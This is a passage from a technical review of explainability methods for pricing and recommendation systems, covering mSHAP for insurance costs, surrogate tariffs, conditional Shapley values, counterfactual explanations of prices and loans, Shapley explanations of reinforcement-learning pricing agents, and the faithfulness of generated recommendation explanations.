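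### Dividing frequency times severity

Car insurers usually predict the cost of a policy in two parts. Frequency is the expected number of claims a year, severity is the average cost of a claim, and their product is the expected cost. SHAP can explain each part, but one set of values is in claims and the other in euros, so an insurer cannot add them. *mSHAP* (Matthews and Hartman, 2021) combines the two sets into one for the expected cost.

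Suppose the average driver has 0.10 claims a year at €2,000 each, an expected cost of €200. For one customer, a young age raises the frequency to 0.15 and an expensive car raises the severity to €3,000, so the expected cost is €450. The increase is €250, but either change alone adds only €100:

- Age alone: 0.05 × €2,000 = €100
- Car alone: 0.10 × €1,000 = €100
- Both together, in addition: 0.05 × €1,000 = €50

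mSHAP splits the last €50 equally, so age and car get €125 each. In this example the result equals the exact Shapley values, because each change adds €100 if it comes first and €150 if it comes second.

In general, let F and S be the average predicted frequency and severity, and let aⱼ and bⱼ be feature j's SHAP values for the two parts. The feature's initial share of the cost is

mⱼ = S·aⱼ + F·bⱼ + ½ Σₖ (aⱼbₖ + bⱼaₖ)

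These shares add up to the customer's expected cost minus F × S, but SHAP values must add up to the expected cost minus the *average* expected cost. This average differs from F × S if drivers with many claims also tend to have expensive ones. If it is €220 instead of €200, the values must total €230 instead of €250, so mSHAP removes €20. It spreads this correction over the features in proportion to the absolute size of their shares, which leaves age and car with €115 each.

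Matthews and Hartman chose this way of spreading the correction because, in simulations, it came closer to KernelSHAP's results than three alternatives. With three features, mSHAP's values matched KernelSHAP's in sign 84.8 per cent of the time and in rank by size 62.5 per cent, whereas random ranks would match a third of the time. KernelSHAP is itself an estimate, so some of the disagreement may come from its own error. The 2,520 simulations also cover only twelve pairs of formulas, combined with different settings of the scoring method.

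mSHAP's main advantage is speed. For five million policies with 45 features each, Matthews and Hartman estimate that KernelSHAP would need 131 days on a laptop and mSHAP less than three hours. An insurer that uses mSHAP for a whole portfolio could still run KernelSHAP on a sample to see how often the signs of the two methods' attributions differ.

### Tariffs that imitate a complex model

Instead of explaining each prediction separately, an insurer can build a tariff that imitates the complex model for all customers. Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts (2025) tested this in *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*. They used motor liability policies from Australia (68,000), Belgium (163,000), France (669,000) and Norway (184,000). Their most accurate model of claim frequency was a hybrid, in which a neural network corrects the predictions of boosted trees. They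 turned it into a surrogate tariff in three steps:

1. They gave every policy the same value of one input, such as an age of 30, and averaged the hybrid's predictions. Repeating this for every age gives a curve called the partial dependence.
2. They grouped values with similar averages, for example ages 30 to 36.
3. They fitted GLMs with different selections of the grouped inputs and kept the one with the best balance between fit and simplicity.

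A partial dependence curve can hide opposite effects because it averages over cases. In an example from Delcaillau and colleagues, raising an input by 1 lowers the output by 5 in half of all cases and raises it by 5 in the other half, so the curve is nearly flat. Holvoet and colleagues also calculated partial dependence for pairs of inputs, which can reveal when the effect of one input depends on the other.

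They built no surrogate for Norway, where every input was already a category. For the other countries, they compared it with an ordinary tariff that they had built carefully without the hybrid. The table shows deviance, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, on one set of policies held back from training:

| Prediction | Ordinary tariff | Surrogate tariff | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
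| Frequency, Australia | 0.3817 | 0.3805 | 0.3782 |
| Frequency, Belgium | 0.5314 | 0.5308 | 0.5279 |
| Frequency, France | 0.2761 | 0.2738 | 0.2695 |
| Severity, Australia | 1.5562 | 1.5433 | 1.5395 |
| Severity, Belgium | 2.2280 | 2.2437 | 2.2365 |
| Severity, France | 1.7083 | 1.7796 | 1.7153 |

For frequency, the surrogate beat the ordinary tariff in all three countries, but it kept only 17 to 35 per cent of the hybrid's advantage. The improvement was statistically significant only in France. For severity, the surrogate did better than the tariff in Australia and worse in Belgium and France. The hybrid was also less accurate than the tariff on these Belgian and French policies, so even a perfect imitation of it would not have helped. The paper also reports a significance test that favours the surrogate for French severity, which is hard to reconcile with the surrogate's higher error.

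Holvoet and colleagues then multiplied frequency by severity and checked how well each tariff separated customers who are cheap to insure from those who are expensive. The surrogate did better in Belgium and France, and the ordinary tariff did better in Australia. These results nearly reverse the severity results, so an insurer could reach different conclusions depending on the measure.

None of these comparisons shows how closely the surrogate follows the hybrid for a particular customer. For three French drivers, the predicted numbers of claims were:

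| Driver | Surrogate tariff | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Medium risk | 0.106 | 0.101 |
| High risk | 0.361 | 0.519 |

The high-risk driver is a 72-year-old in Corsica with a bad claims record, for whom the surrogate's prediction is 30 per cent too low. At €2,000 a claim, the expected cost is €722 under the surrogate and €1,038 under the hybrid. If the insurer sets the premium from the surrogate tariff, the tariff's factors show exactly how the prediction was calculated. But if it uses the hybrid and shows the customer only the tariff, the explanation leaves out €316 of the expected cost.

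### Rating factors that move together

Insurers' records contain many correlated inputs, such as a driver's age and bonus-malus level. French drivers start at a level of 100, which falls by 5 per cent for each accident-free year and rises after an accident. The lowest level, 50, takes at least ten years to reach, so no 20-year-old can have it.

SHAP can fill in absent features independently of the known ones or only with values that match them. Matching requires the average prediction for every possible set of known features, and the French data have nine features and therefore 512 sets. Richman and Wüthrich estimate all of these averages with a single neural network, which they call a conditional expectation network. They train it on three kinds of example:

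- complete records, with the original model's prediction as the target;
- a fully masked record, with the average prediction as the target;
- records in which each feature has a 50 per cent chance of being masked, again with the original model's prediction as the target.

In the partly masked records, the same visible values occur with many different hidden ones. The network doesn't receive the hidden values, so its squared error is lowest when it predicts the average over them.

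For a typical driver, the two versions of SHAP gave similar results. For a 20-year-old, independent replacement gave the bonus-malus level a large attribution, because it ran the model on 20-year-olds with levels no driver that age can have. Richman and Wüthrich prefer the matching version in such cases.

Their results also show how correlated inputs can hide each other's importance. The data describe a driver's home by population density and by an area code from rural to urban, which give almost the same information. Adding either one to a model that lacked both improved the predictions more than adding the car's power or fuel type did. But leaving out only the density raised the prediction error by just 0.04 per cent, and leaving out only the area code slightly lowered it, so an insurer that removed one input at a time might conclude that neither mattered. When Richman and Wüthrich used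 Shapley values to divide the model's improvement in accuracy among the inputs, density and area code got similar shares.

The matching version can still credit an input that the model never uses, and here it also depends on a second network. With all features visible, that network predicted claims as accurately as the original model. With one feature visible, its predictions were close to the averages in the data. This comparison with averages is harder for larger sets of visible features, because few customers share the same values for all of them.

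### Reading the market from the model

An attribution describes a model, but researchers often read it as a fact about customers or markets. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5 per cent treated the explanations as evidence about the real world. The share was 16 per cent in leading business journals. Its examples include papers that use SHAP values to infer which smartphone features customers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests.

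To measure how misleading this can be, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each. The datasets covered every combination of three levels of four properties: the number of features, the strength of their correlation, and the numbers of non-linear terms and interactions. The researchers tried several types of model on each dataset, explained the most accurate one, and compared the explanation with the rule that had generated the data. They used two scores:

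- **Direction** is the share of changes to a feature for which the explanation and the true outcome move the same way.
- **Strength** is the rank correlation between the features' importance in the model and in the true rule.

LIME and SHAP both scored highly on average, but each fell to about 0.5 on one score in the worst cases. For LIME, this was the direction score, so its directions in those cases were no better than guessing. For SHAP, it was the strength score, which is a rank correlation, so a score of 0.5 means the order of importance was still partly right.

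Correlation between features was the main property of the data that lowered the scores. More accurate models had better explanations on average, but high accuracy did not guarantee good explanations. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues took the ten best models, whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of one another. In one dataset, the same feature ranked anywhere from 1st to 11th out of 20, depending on the model.

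Across the datasets, agreement between the ten models' SHAP rankings correlated at 0.79 with the strength score but only 0.33 with the direction score. A seller could therefore train several models and distrust a ranking that changes from one to the next, but agreement is much weaker evidence about whether a feature raises or lowers sales. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means.

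In this study, Wang and colleagues obtained the true importance by applying SHAP to the true rule, so the strength score mainly measures how far the trained model differs from that rule. A low score therefore does not show that SHAP was unfaithful. The simulations are also easier than a real market, because the model receives everything that affects the outcome except random noise.

Surrogates can move an explanation still further from the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures how well a weighted sum can imitate a whole network with a *linearity score*:

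λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

Here f is the network and g is the weighted sum, including a constant, that comes closest to it. A score of 1 means g matches the network exactly, and 0 means g does no better than always predicting the network's average output.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92. Eshbaugh then compared each model's predictions with the true costs, using R², the share of the variation in costs that a model accounts for. The network reached 0.87, its surrogate 0.67, and a weighted sum fitted directly to the costs 0.78. The surrogate therefore described the network well but medical costs poorly. This result comes from one network and one dataset, but in general an actuary who wants the best linear summary of costs should fit it to the costs rather than to a network's predictions.

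Eshbaugh found a similar separation for Californian house prices. He trained the models on the middle 80 per cent of the income range and tested them on both that group and the top 10 per cent. The surrogate imitated the network equally well in both groups, with a linearity score of about 0.65. Its error in predicting prices was 38 per cent higher than the network's in the middle group but 9 per cent lower in the top group, where the network's predictions were much worse.

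### Past prices and price sensitivity

Sellers particularly want to know how a different price would affect sales. Their records are badly suited to answering this, because sellers usually raised prices when they expected high demand.

Suppose a hotel charges €80 on quiet nights, when it gets 40 bookings, and €120 on busy nights, when it gets 60. Each extra euro reduces bookings by 0.5, but busy nights attract many more travellers. A model that receives only the price would therefore predict more bookings at higher prices, the opposite of the price's true effect.

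Telling the model which nights are busy does not solve the problem. The price and the season have always changed together, so at least three formulas fit the records perfectly:

| Formula for bookings (busy = 1 or 0) | SHAP value of price, busy night | SHAP value of season, busy night | Prediction for a busy night at €80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × price | +10 | 0 | 40 |
| 40 + 20 × busy | 0 | +10 | 60 |
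| 80 + 40 × busy − 0.5 × price | −10 | +20 | 80 |

Only the last formula describes travellers correctly, but training could produce any of the formulas, and the SHAP values would be faithful to each one. The −10 in the last row compares €120 with the average price of €100, so the manager would have to divide it by 20 to get the price sensitivity, which is a loss of half a booking per euro.

Delcaillau and colleagues describe a medical case with the same problem. Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors treated them more aggressively, so a model learned to predict a lower risk for them. A doctor who trusted the prediction and treated them less aggressively would put them in danger. The hospital's records included the effects of past treatment, just as the hotel's include the effects of past pricing.

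The hotel can find out which formula is right by charging €80 on a few busy nights chosen at random. About 80 bookings on those nights would support the last formula, and about 40 would support the first. If the hotel cannot experiment, it can look for an instrumental variable, something that changed the price without otherwise affecting demand. A rise in laundry costs might qualify, if the hotel passed it on to guests on quiet and busy nights alike.

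## From predicted demand to the price charged

A hotel that experiments with its prices can forecast travellers' demand accurately. A faithful explanation of that forecast can still be a false explanation of the price, because the best price depends on both how high demand is and how fast it falls as the price rises.

### How the best price depends on demand

Suppose a hostel expects to sell a − bp beds at a price of p euros, and each occupied bed costs it c euros. Its profit is

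(p − c)(a − bp)

As the price rises, this profit changes at a rate of a + bc − 2bp, which is positive at low prices and negative at high ones. Profit is highest where the rate is zero:

p = (a + bc) / (2b)

On an ordinary night, a = 100, b = 2 and c = 10, so the best price is 120/4 = €30. At that price the hostel sells 40 beds and earns €800. The table adds two other kinds of night, and its attributions compare each night's forecast with that of an ordinary night, both at €30.

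| Night | Demand at price p | Demand at €30 | Attribution for demand | Best price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 − 2p | 40 | – | €30 |
| Holiday | 200 − 4p | 80 | +40 | €30 |
| Regular guests | 70 − p | 40 | 0 | €40 |

The holiday doubles demand at every price, so its attribution is 40 extra beds, but the price is the same as on any other night. A guest who saw this explanation would probably conclude that the holiday had raised the price. Regular guests are loyal to the hostel and care less about the price. At €30 they book the usual 40 beds, so their attribution is zero, but the best price rises by €10. At €40 the hostel sells them 30 beds and makes a profit of €900, compared with €800 at €30.

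The difference comes from the two effects of raising the price by €1. The hostel earns €1 more on each bed it still sells, but loses the margin on the b beds it no longer sells. On an ordinary night at €30, it would gain about €40 and lose 2 × €20 = €40, so it has no reason to change the price. The holiday doubles both amounts, so they still cancel. With regular guests, the gain stays at €40 but the loss halves to €20, so raising the price increases profit. An attribution for demand at one price contains no information about this loss.

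The holiday does raise the price when the hostel runs short of beds. If the hostel has only 60 beds, it cannot serve the 80 guests who would come at €30, so it earns most by raising the price to €35, where demand falls to 60. With 40 beds, the best price is €40. The holiday's attribution for demand at €30 is +40 however many beds the hostel has, because the number of beds is not an input to the forecast.

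### Reasons for a prediction and reasons for a decision

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue more generally that explaining a prediction and explaining a decision based on it are different tasks. They use a system that acts whenever a score reaches 1, as a shop might when it decides whether to offer a discount. The score depends on three inputs, each of which is 1 for the case in question and 0 when absent. They compare three scoring functions:

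| Score | Shapley values for the score | Shapley values for the decision | Smallest removals that reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₃ + 10x₂x₃ | 6, 6, 10 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | x₁ and x₂ together |
| x₁x₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | x₁ alone, or x₂ alone |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ + 3x₁x₂x₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Any one of the three |

In the first function, x₃ has the largest Shapley value for the score but no effect on the decision. It adds points only when x₁ or x₂ is present, and either of those alone already brings the score to 1.

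Computing Shapley values for the decision removes that error but gives all three functions the same values, even though a customer would have to change different inputs to reverse each decision. The last function also shows that an input with a Shapley value of zero can matter. Adding x₃ turns a refusal into an offer when both other inputs are present, and an offer into a refusal when only one is. These effects cancel in the average, but this customer would lose the discount without x₃.

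Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose counterfactual explanations instead, and change an input by moving it to a chosen replacement value, such as the average. Their search works as follows:

1. It starts with no inputs changed and tries changing each one.
2. It takes the combination that has lowered the score most and tries adding each remaining input.
3. When a combination reverses the decision, it checks every subset for a smaller one that also works.
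4. It records the result and continues looking for other explanations, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The user can set a penalty for each change to steer the search toward practical changes and away from impossible ones, such as a different age. The search can miss some explanations because it tries only promising combinations.

### The loan study

The researchers tested the method on 71,938 three-year loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform, all at 13 per cent interest. They trained a model on 70 per cent of the loans to predict the probability of default from 12 inputs. A simulated lender then refused any of the remaining applications with a predicted probability above 23 per cent.

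When the researchers applied SHAP to the lender's decisions, two of the refused applicants had the same most important inputs. But one refusal had six counterfactual explanations and the other had 15, and the only one they shared was that the loan was too large. The lender would also have approved the first applicant's loan, for example, if the applicant's income and length of credit history had both been average.

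For the second applicant, the researchers then allowed only the loan amount and the income to change. Correcting either one was enough for approval, and SHAP gave each a value of 0.5. When they lowered the lender's limit by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant had to correct both. SHAP still gave each a value of 0.5, although the applicant now needed different advice.

Counterfactual explanations depend on the replacement values, just as deletion tests depend on the baseline. The first applicant wanted to borrow $16,122 more than the average borrower and earned $9,065 less. When the researchers instead used the values they would expect for similar approved applicants, the loan was only $123 too large but the income was $32,568 too low, so low income became the only explanation for the refusal.

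The study therefore does not show that counterfactual explanations are unaffected by the choices that affect SHAP. It is also about what would change a decision, which is what counterfactuals are designed to show. Its strongest evidence against using attributions for this purpose comes from changing the limit, which changed the correct answer but not the attribution.

A further test combined two models, much as an insurer combines frequency and severity models. A charity's system multiplied the predicted probability of a donation by its predicted size, and sent letters to the households with the highest results. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value for the predicted donation, yet this input was part of all six counterfactual explanations found for sending the letter.

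### Counterfactual explanations of a price

Unlike a loan decision, which has two possible outcomes, a price can change by as little as a cent. Almost any change of input would alter the price and so count as an explanation. A customer therefore has to ask about a particular alternative, such as why a bed costs €30 and not €26.

*Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (2023) defines two kinds of explanation for systems that make a forecast and then optimise a decision. A relative explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that would make a given alternative better than the actual decision. An absolute explanation is the smallest change that would make that alternative the best decision. For the hostel on an ordinary night, suppose only the cost of a bed, c, can change from its present €10. The alternative price of €26 earns 48 × (26 − c), and the actual price of €30 earns 40 × (30 −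 c). The lower price is better than €30 if the cost falls below €6, but it is the best price only if the cost falls to €2. Both explanations are true of the price rule, so the hostel has to say which one it is giving.

The definition can also change which inputs appear in the explanation. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024), a supplier wants to know how far to cut its prices so that a buyer's planning system will order its beans and wheat. Under one definition, the supplier has to cut only its wheat price, from 300 to 112.4. Under another, it has to cut both prices, wheat from 300 to 227.6 and beans from 800 to 255.4.

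Sellers can use the same approach to decide what to change about a product. *Profit-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Product Improvement* (2026), a study of manga sales in Japan, predicts demand from a product's price and attributes. It also includes production costs, so its counterfactuals concern profit rather than demand alone. It assigns no adjustment cost to price changes because changing other attributes costs much more. But its suggestions are reliable only if the forecast estimates price sensitivity accurately.

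Counterfactuals about prices also fit the EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on credit assessments, in which the court accepted that counterfactual statements may be a sufficient explanation. To produce counterfactuals about prices, a company has to run the whole system, including its price rule, not just the demand forecast.

### Applying SHAP to the price itself

A defender of SHAP can reply that the analyst has explained the wrong output. If the model includes both the forecast and the price rule, SHAP can divide the price among the inputs instead of the demand. This corrects both errors in the hostel example. Compared with an ordinary night, SHAP now attributes €0 to the holiday and +€10 to the regular guests. The analyst can also include the number of beds and any price cap as inputs. The main drawback is computing time, because the system has to find a new best price for every combination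 of inputs that SHAP evaluates.

Averaging still hides how the inputs combine, as it did for the tent and the stove. Suppose the hostel has 100 beds and a school group has booked 40. On an ordinary night, the remaining 60 are more than enough and the price stays at €30. On a holiday without the group, the hostel has room for all 80 guests and the price is again €30. With both the holiday and the group, the price is €35, and SHAP attributes €2.50 to each. If it weren't a holiday, a bed would cost €30, not the €32.50 a guest might infer from the SHAP values.

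SHAP values for a decision can also be unstable when there are many inputs. Fernández-Loría and colleagues simulated a company that sends an advert to Facebook users who seem to be over 50. They ran SHAP five times to explain the decision to target one user who had liked 64 pages. Only one page was among the three most important in all five runs, and the top three were the same in every run only after the researchers used eight times as many samples.

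Jumps cause more trouble for local surrogates such as LIME. Many sellers use a fixed set of prices. Suppose the hostel charges only multiples of €5 and picks the most profitable one. On an ordinary night, its price is €30 as long as a bed costs it between €5 and €15, and then jumps to €35. The cost is now €14, and an analyst fits a straight line to the prices at two sampled costs:

| Sampled costs | Prices | Fitted effect of €1 of extra cost |
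|---|---|---|
| €13.50 and €14.50 | €30 and €30 | €0 |
| €12 and €16 | €30 and €35 | +€1.25 |
| €4 and €24 | €25 and €35 | +€0.50 |

Each line passes through its two samples, so the surrogate fit is perfect in every row. But no line shows that the price stays the same until the cost reaches €15 and then rises by €5.

A cap can make risk factors disappear from a local explanation. The motor insurer's rule sets a price of €260 for an expected cost of €200, then caps it at €242 because last year's premium was €220. If an analyst samples only small changes, the cap applies to every variant, so the surrogate assigns a coefficient of 0 to the driver's age and postcode and 1.1 to last year's premium. The surrogate is faithful for small changes, but the driver would pay less if the expected cost fell below about €186. A counterfactual explanation can include that threshold.

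When a rule links several decisions, separate explanations of those decisions can contradict each other. In *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025) describe a system that chooses two quantities that share a limit of 10. They fit a separate line to each quantity, as LIME would. Together, the fitted quantities use 11.7, exceeding the limit. Similarly, separate surrogates for the prices of a suite and a single room could break a rule that the suite must cost more.

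Otto and colleagues' own method, CLEMO, fits the lines jointly and penalises predictions that break the limits, which discourages contradictions but doesn't rule them out. Otto and colleagues tested it on route planning and packing problems, not on prices, and note that explanations based on input features are scarce for optimisation. These difficulties largely disappear if the price is itself a sum of amounts for a product's attributes, as in the system that Sethuraman (2026) proposes in *Learning to Price*.

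### Prices set by reinforcement learning

Some pricing systems use reinforcement learning instead of a separate forecast and price rule. The program, called an agent, receives a reward after each action and learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation to collect the most reward over time. For a pricing agent, the situation might include the stock and recent sales, the action is a price, and the reward is profit. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come.

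An attribution can therefore explain the agent's value estimate, its chosen action or the reward it earns. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, found that earlier studies had applied SHAP software to policies or value functions without working out what the results meant. Their example is an agent on a small grid where the best move is always north. In one square, the agent's vertical position has a Shapley value of −0.5 for the value estimate, because knowing it lowers the predicted reward from 8.5 to 8. But hiding the position from the agent would not change its moves or its reward, so the position's contribution to performance is zero.

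The same split occurs with prices. Suppose three hostels each use an agent with a single input, which can take two values that are equally common. If the input is hidden, the agent picks at random between the two prices it would otherwise charge. The first agent knows whether it is a holiday, and the third knows whether the guests are regulars. The second charges €32 when it rains and €28 when it doesn't, although rain has no effect on demand and both prices earn €792. The Shapley values for one night are:

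| What the agent knows | Estimated profit | Price | Profit earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a holiday | +€400 | €0 | €0 |
| It is raining | €0 | +€2 | €0 |
| The guests are not regulars | −€50 | −€5 | +€100 |

The holiday raises the agent's expected profit, but knowing about it does not help the agent choose a price. Rain changes the price without changing the profit. In the last row, an ordinary night is less profitable than a night with regulars, so the value estimate falls. Yet knowing that the guests are not regulars stops the agent from charging €40, which would earn €600 instead of €800. This information is worth €100 on average, although its attribution for the value estimate is negative.

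To measure how much each input contributes to an agent's performance, Beechey and colleagues hide some inputs in one situation. The agent chooses as it would on average given the inputs it can still see, then continues with full information, and the researchers record its total reward. This total includes later effects that looking at a single night would miss, such as a low price today that leaves no stock for tomorrow.

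*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) extends the theory to actions on a continuous scale, which would include prices. For such actions, the paper attributes the agent's average action to the agent's inputs but gives no worked example.

Their framework mainly uses conditional averages, so it can credit inputs the policy ignores, just as conditional Shapley values credited the insurer's unused garage field. In one example, a car follows the arrows on road signs, but the distance shown on each sign gets as much credit for a turn as the arrow does.

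Calculating Shapley values exactly is also impractical for most real agents. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate the values and update them as the agent learns. Their proofs guarantee correct values only if the networks are flexible enough and perfectly trained, so an analyst would have to check these networks as well as the agent.

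### Tests on bidding and pricing agents

The closest direct test used agents that bid for advertising space. In the University of Edinburgh master's thesis *From Kernel to Permutation Estimator*, Chen (2023) trained these agents in simulated auctions and used SHAP to explain their bids. Each agent saw eight random inputs, which Chen had multiplied by weights from −4 to 8. Chen expected inputs with larger weights to matter more to the bid because they vary more.

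SHAP partly matched this expectation. The input with a weight of 8 ranked first and the one with a weight of 0 ranked last, but an input with a weight of −2 ranked above those with weights of 4 and −4. SHAP could still be right, because the weights describe the inputs and not the policy the agent learned from them. When Chen gave all the inputs equal weights, they still differed in importance.

Chen also reversed the signs of the weights, saw no matching reversal in the SHAP values, and counted this as a limitation of SHAP. The test cannot support that conclusion, because the inputs followed a bell curve centred on zero. Multiplying an input by −4 therefore gives the same distribution as multiplying it by 4, and there is no reason to expect a newly trained agent to react in the opposite way.

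The thesis gives clearer evidence about estimation error. With eight inputs and 800 background examples, average agreement with the exact values was 88 per cent for KernelSHAP and 94 per cent for a method that samples feature orders. With 80 background examples, KernelSHAP's agreement fell to 62 per cent. A company that uses fewer background examples to shorten the calculation could give customers noticeably different reasons for the same price.

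In *Skatinamasis mokymasis pasitikėjimo vertai rekomendacinei sistemai ir dinaminei kainodarai*, a master's thesis from Kaunas University of Technology, Bautronis (2025) studied an agent that set prices for simulated customers in an online shop modelled on real transactions. The agent earned €4.71 million, compared with €4.18 million for the baseline strategy. Bautronis reports that, according to SHAP, stock levels, changes in demand and price sensitivity had the largest positive influence on the agent's actions, while hoarding stock and raising prices in unfavourable conditions contributed negatively. But raising a price is itself an action, so part of this result may describe the agent's reward rather than the reasons for its choice. The thesis's summary presents the attributions as the agent's reasons but doesn't report a test of their faithfulness.

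There is almost no direct evidence about pricing systems in commercial use. Chen and Bautronis used simulated markets, Beechey and colleagues used games and grid puzzles, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues simulated the lender's decisions. None of them compared an explanation with how a company set a price for real customers. That comparison would require access to the forecast, the price rule and every cap or manual override that applied when the price was set.

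## Why unfaithful explanations can still convince

Customers given a reason for a recommendation or a price rarely see the scores, forecast or price rule behind it, so they can judge whether the reason makes sense but not whether it matches what the system did. For a long time, researchers evaluated explanations of recommendations in much the same way.

### How evaluation came to reward plausibility

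Zhang and Chen separate an explanation's effects on users from its fidelity to the recommender. These effects include persuasion, satisfaction, trust and better or faster decisions. A company can measure them by showing explanations to some customers and not to others, without examining the model. The bookshop's note about roses would probably do well in such an experiment, because gardeners would find it sensible and click on the manual, even though the manual's score depends mostly on a phone charger.

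Free-text explanations can be tested more easily, by comparing them with users' reviews. Many systems predict how a user will rate an item and generate a short text to go with the rating. Researchers train these systems on customers' reviews and treat the user's actual review as the correct explanation. *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) lists the metrics used for 20 earlier systems. For 19 of them, these included BLEU or ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that a generated text shares with the review. Some of the outputs hardly explain anything. One system's text for a hotel was "good value", and another's for a film began "i'm not a big fan of mel gibson".

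Shared words are also a poor guide to meaning. In an example from Sani and colleagues, a good paraphrase of a sentence about a rooftop bar's view at sunset gets a BLEU score of 0.00. BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by meaning, but it gives 0.94 out of 1 to the scrambled sentence "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I". Even a metric that fixed both faults would not show how the recommender works, because the customer wrote the review after buying the item, without knowing how the system had chosen it.

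Even a score labelled "fidelity" may not measure faithfulness. *Learning Post-Hoc Causal Explanations for Recommendation* (2020) uses "model fidelity" to mean the percentage of recommendations that a method can explain. A method that attached a random past purchase to every recommendation would score 100 per cent. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing* (2025) uses "fidelity" to mean that the explanation includes accurate information.

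### Whether fidelity has to come first

Noam Koenigstein, who worked on both LXR and SPINRec, objected to this style of evaluation in a 2025 paper, *Without Fidelity, Explanations Are Just Stories*. Barkan and colleagues, including Koenigstein, cite it for the argument that an explanation without fidelity can look plausible but fail to reveal why the system recommended an item. They add that the field has often overlooked this problem by focusing on persuasion and satisfaction. On this view, fidelity has to come first, because a customer's trust in a false explanation is misplaced.

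The opposing argument is that an explanation can help shoppers choose even if it doesn't reflect how the system works. A diner who learns that a restaurant has outdoor tables can use that information regardless of why the recommender picked the restaurant. Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira took this approach when they used simple algorithms to explain why an item may suit a user. Xie, McAuley and Majumder (2022), who criticize generated explanations, accept in *On Faithfulness and Coherence of Language Explanations for Recommendation Systems* that the right evaluation depends on the use, and that a good system need not be faithful, plausible and coherent all at once.

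This defence works for statements about the item, such as "This manual has a chapter on roses", which helps a gardener regardless of how the recommender chose the manual. It fails for "We recommend this manual because you bought a book about roses", which is a false claim about the recommender.

*Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) gives a similar example. A recommender suggests *The Bourne Identity* because people with similar viewing habits liked it, but the explanation says that the film has a spy as its hero, like others the viewer enjoys. The explanation is unfaithful even though what it says about the film is true. Maes and colleagues suggest saying instead that people who liked those spy films also liked this one, which is about as short and as easy to understand. They also note that a company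 might present a recommendation in a style that does not match its algorithm to make the system look more advanced or more respectful of privacy.

An explanation that helps people choose has to leave things out. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that omitting secondary factors makes an explanation less complete but not less faithful, as long as what remains is true. It also warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation invites too much trust where the stakes are highest.

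The two goals conflict more directly when the true reason is unwelcome. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) proposes extending faithfulness to the user's preferences, so that a factually correct explanation fails if it contradicts what the user likes. Suppose a guest wants quiet, but a recommender suggests a hotel because of its lively bar. An explanation that mentions only the hotel's garden would fit the guest's preferences but hide the recommender's mistake. Mentioning the bar would serve the guest better, because they could then choose another hotel.

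### Three checks on a generated text

A language model can turn an attribution, or just a purchase history, into a fluent paragraph of reasons. Researchers can check that paragraph against the attribution, the user's reviews or the recommender itself, and each check can give a different result.

Suppose a travel site's recommender gives a hotel a score of 0.80 for a guest who once stayed at a ski lodge. Without that stay, the score would be 0.30. A SHAP calculation with too few samples wrongly gives the largest value to the hotel's gym, which barely affects the score. The guest later writes a review praising the breakfast, which the recommender has no information about.

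| Reason given in the text | Matches the attribution | Matches the guest's review | Matches the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gym | Yes | No | No |
| The breakfast | No | Yes | No |
| The stay at the ski lodge | No | No | Yes |

Agreement with the attribution is the easiest to enforce. In *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*, Leng, Liu and Ruiz describe MG-GAT, a restaurant recommender. It gives a language model a short list of restaurants the user has liked, chosen by attention weight, and a list of relevant features. The language model must state which of these it uses, and the software rejects any text that cites a restaurant or feature outside the lists.

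This stops the language model from inventing reasons, but any error in the lists passes into the text. MG-GAT uses links between friends to predict ratings, but the lists give the language model only the information about restaurants. The text therefore could not include a user's friends as a reason for a high score, even if they were the main one.

### Six systems checked against reviews

*On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) measures how well generated texts agree with reviews in five categories of Amazon products. It uses a language model, Llama 3, to split each review into single statements, each with a topic and a positive, negative or neutral opinion. In the paper's example, a sweater review yields three statements: the design is cute, the material feels cheap and the size is accurate. The procedure leaves out the reviewer's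 remark about buying the sweater for a sister because that is not a reason to like or dislike the sweater.

Another version of Llama then scored the texts from six systems on precision and recall. Precision is the share of a text's statements that the review supports, and recall is the share of the review's statements that the text covers. If a system wrote that the sweater has a cute design, is warm, washes well and costs little, its precision would be 25 per cent and its recall 33 per cent.

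The texts closely resembled the reference explanations in meaning, with BERTScores of 0.81 to 0.90. But average precision ranged from 4.38 per cent (the NRT system on toys) to 32.88 per cent (XRec on sports goods), and recall ranged from 0.27 to 29.86 per cent. The similarity scores also ranked the systems misleadingly. XRec, the only one of the six built on a large language model, was among the worst on similarity but had the highest precision in four of the five categories.

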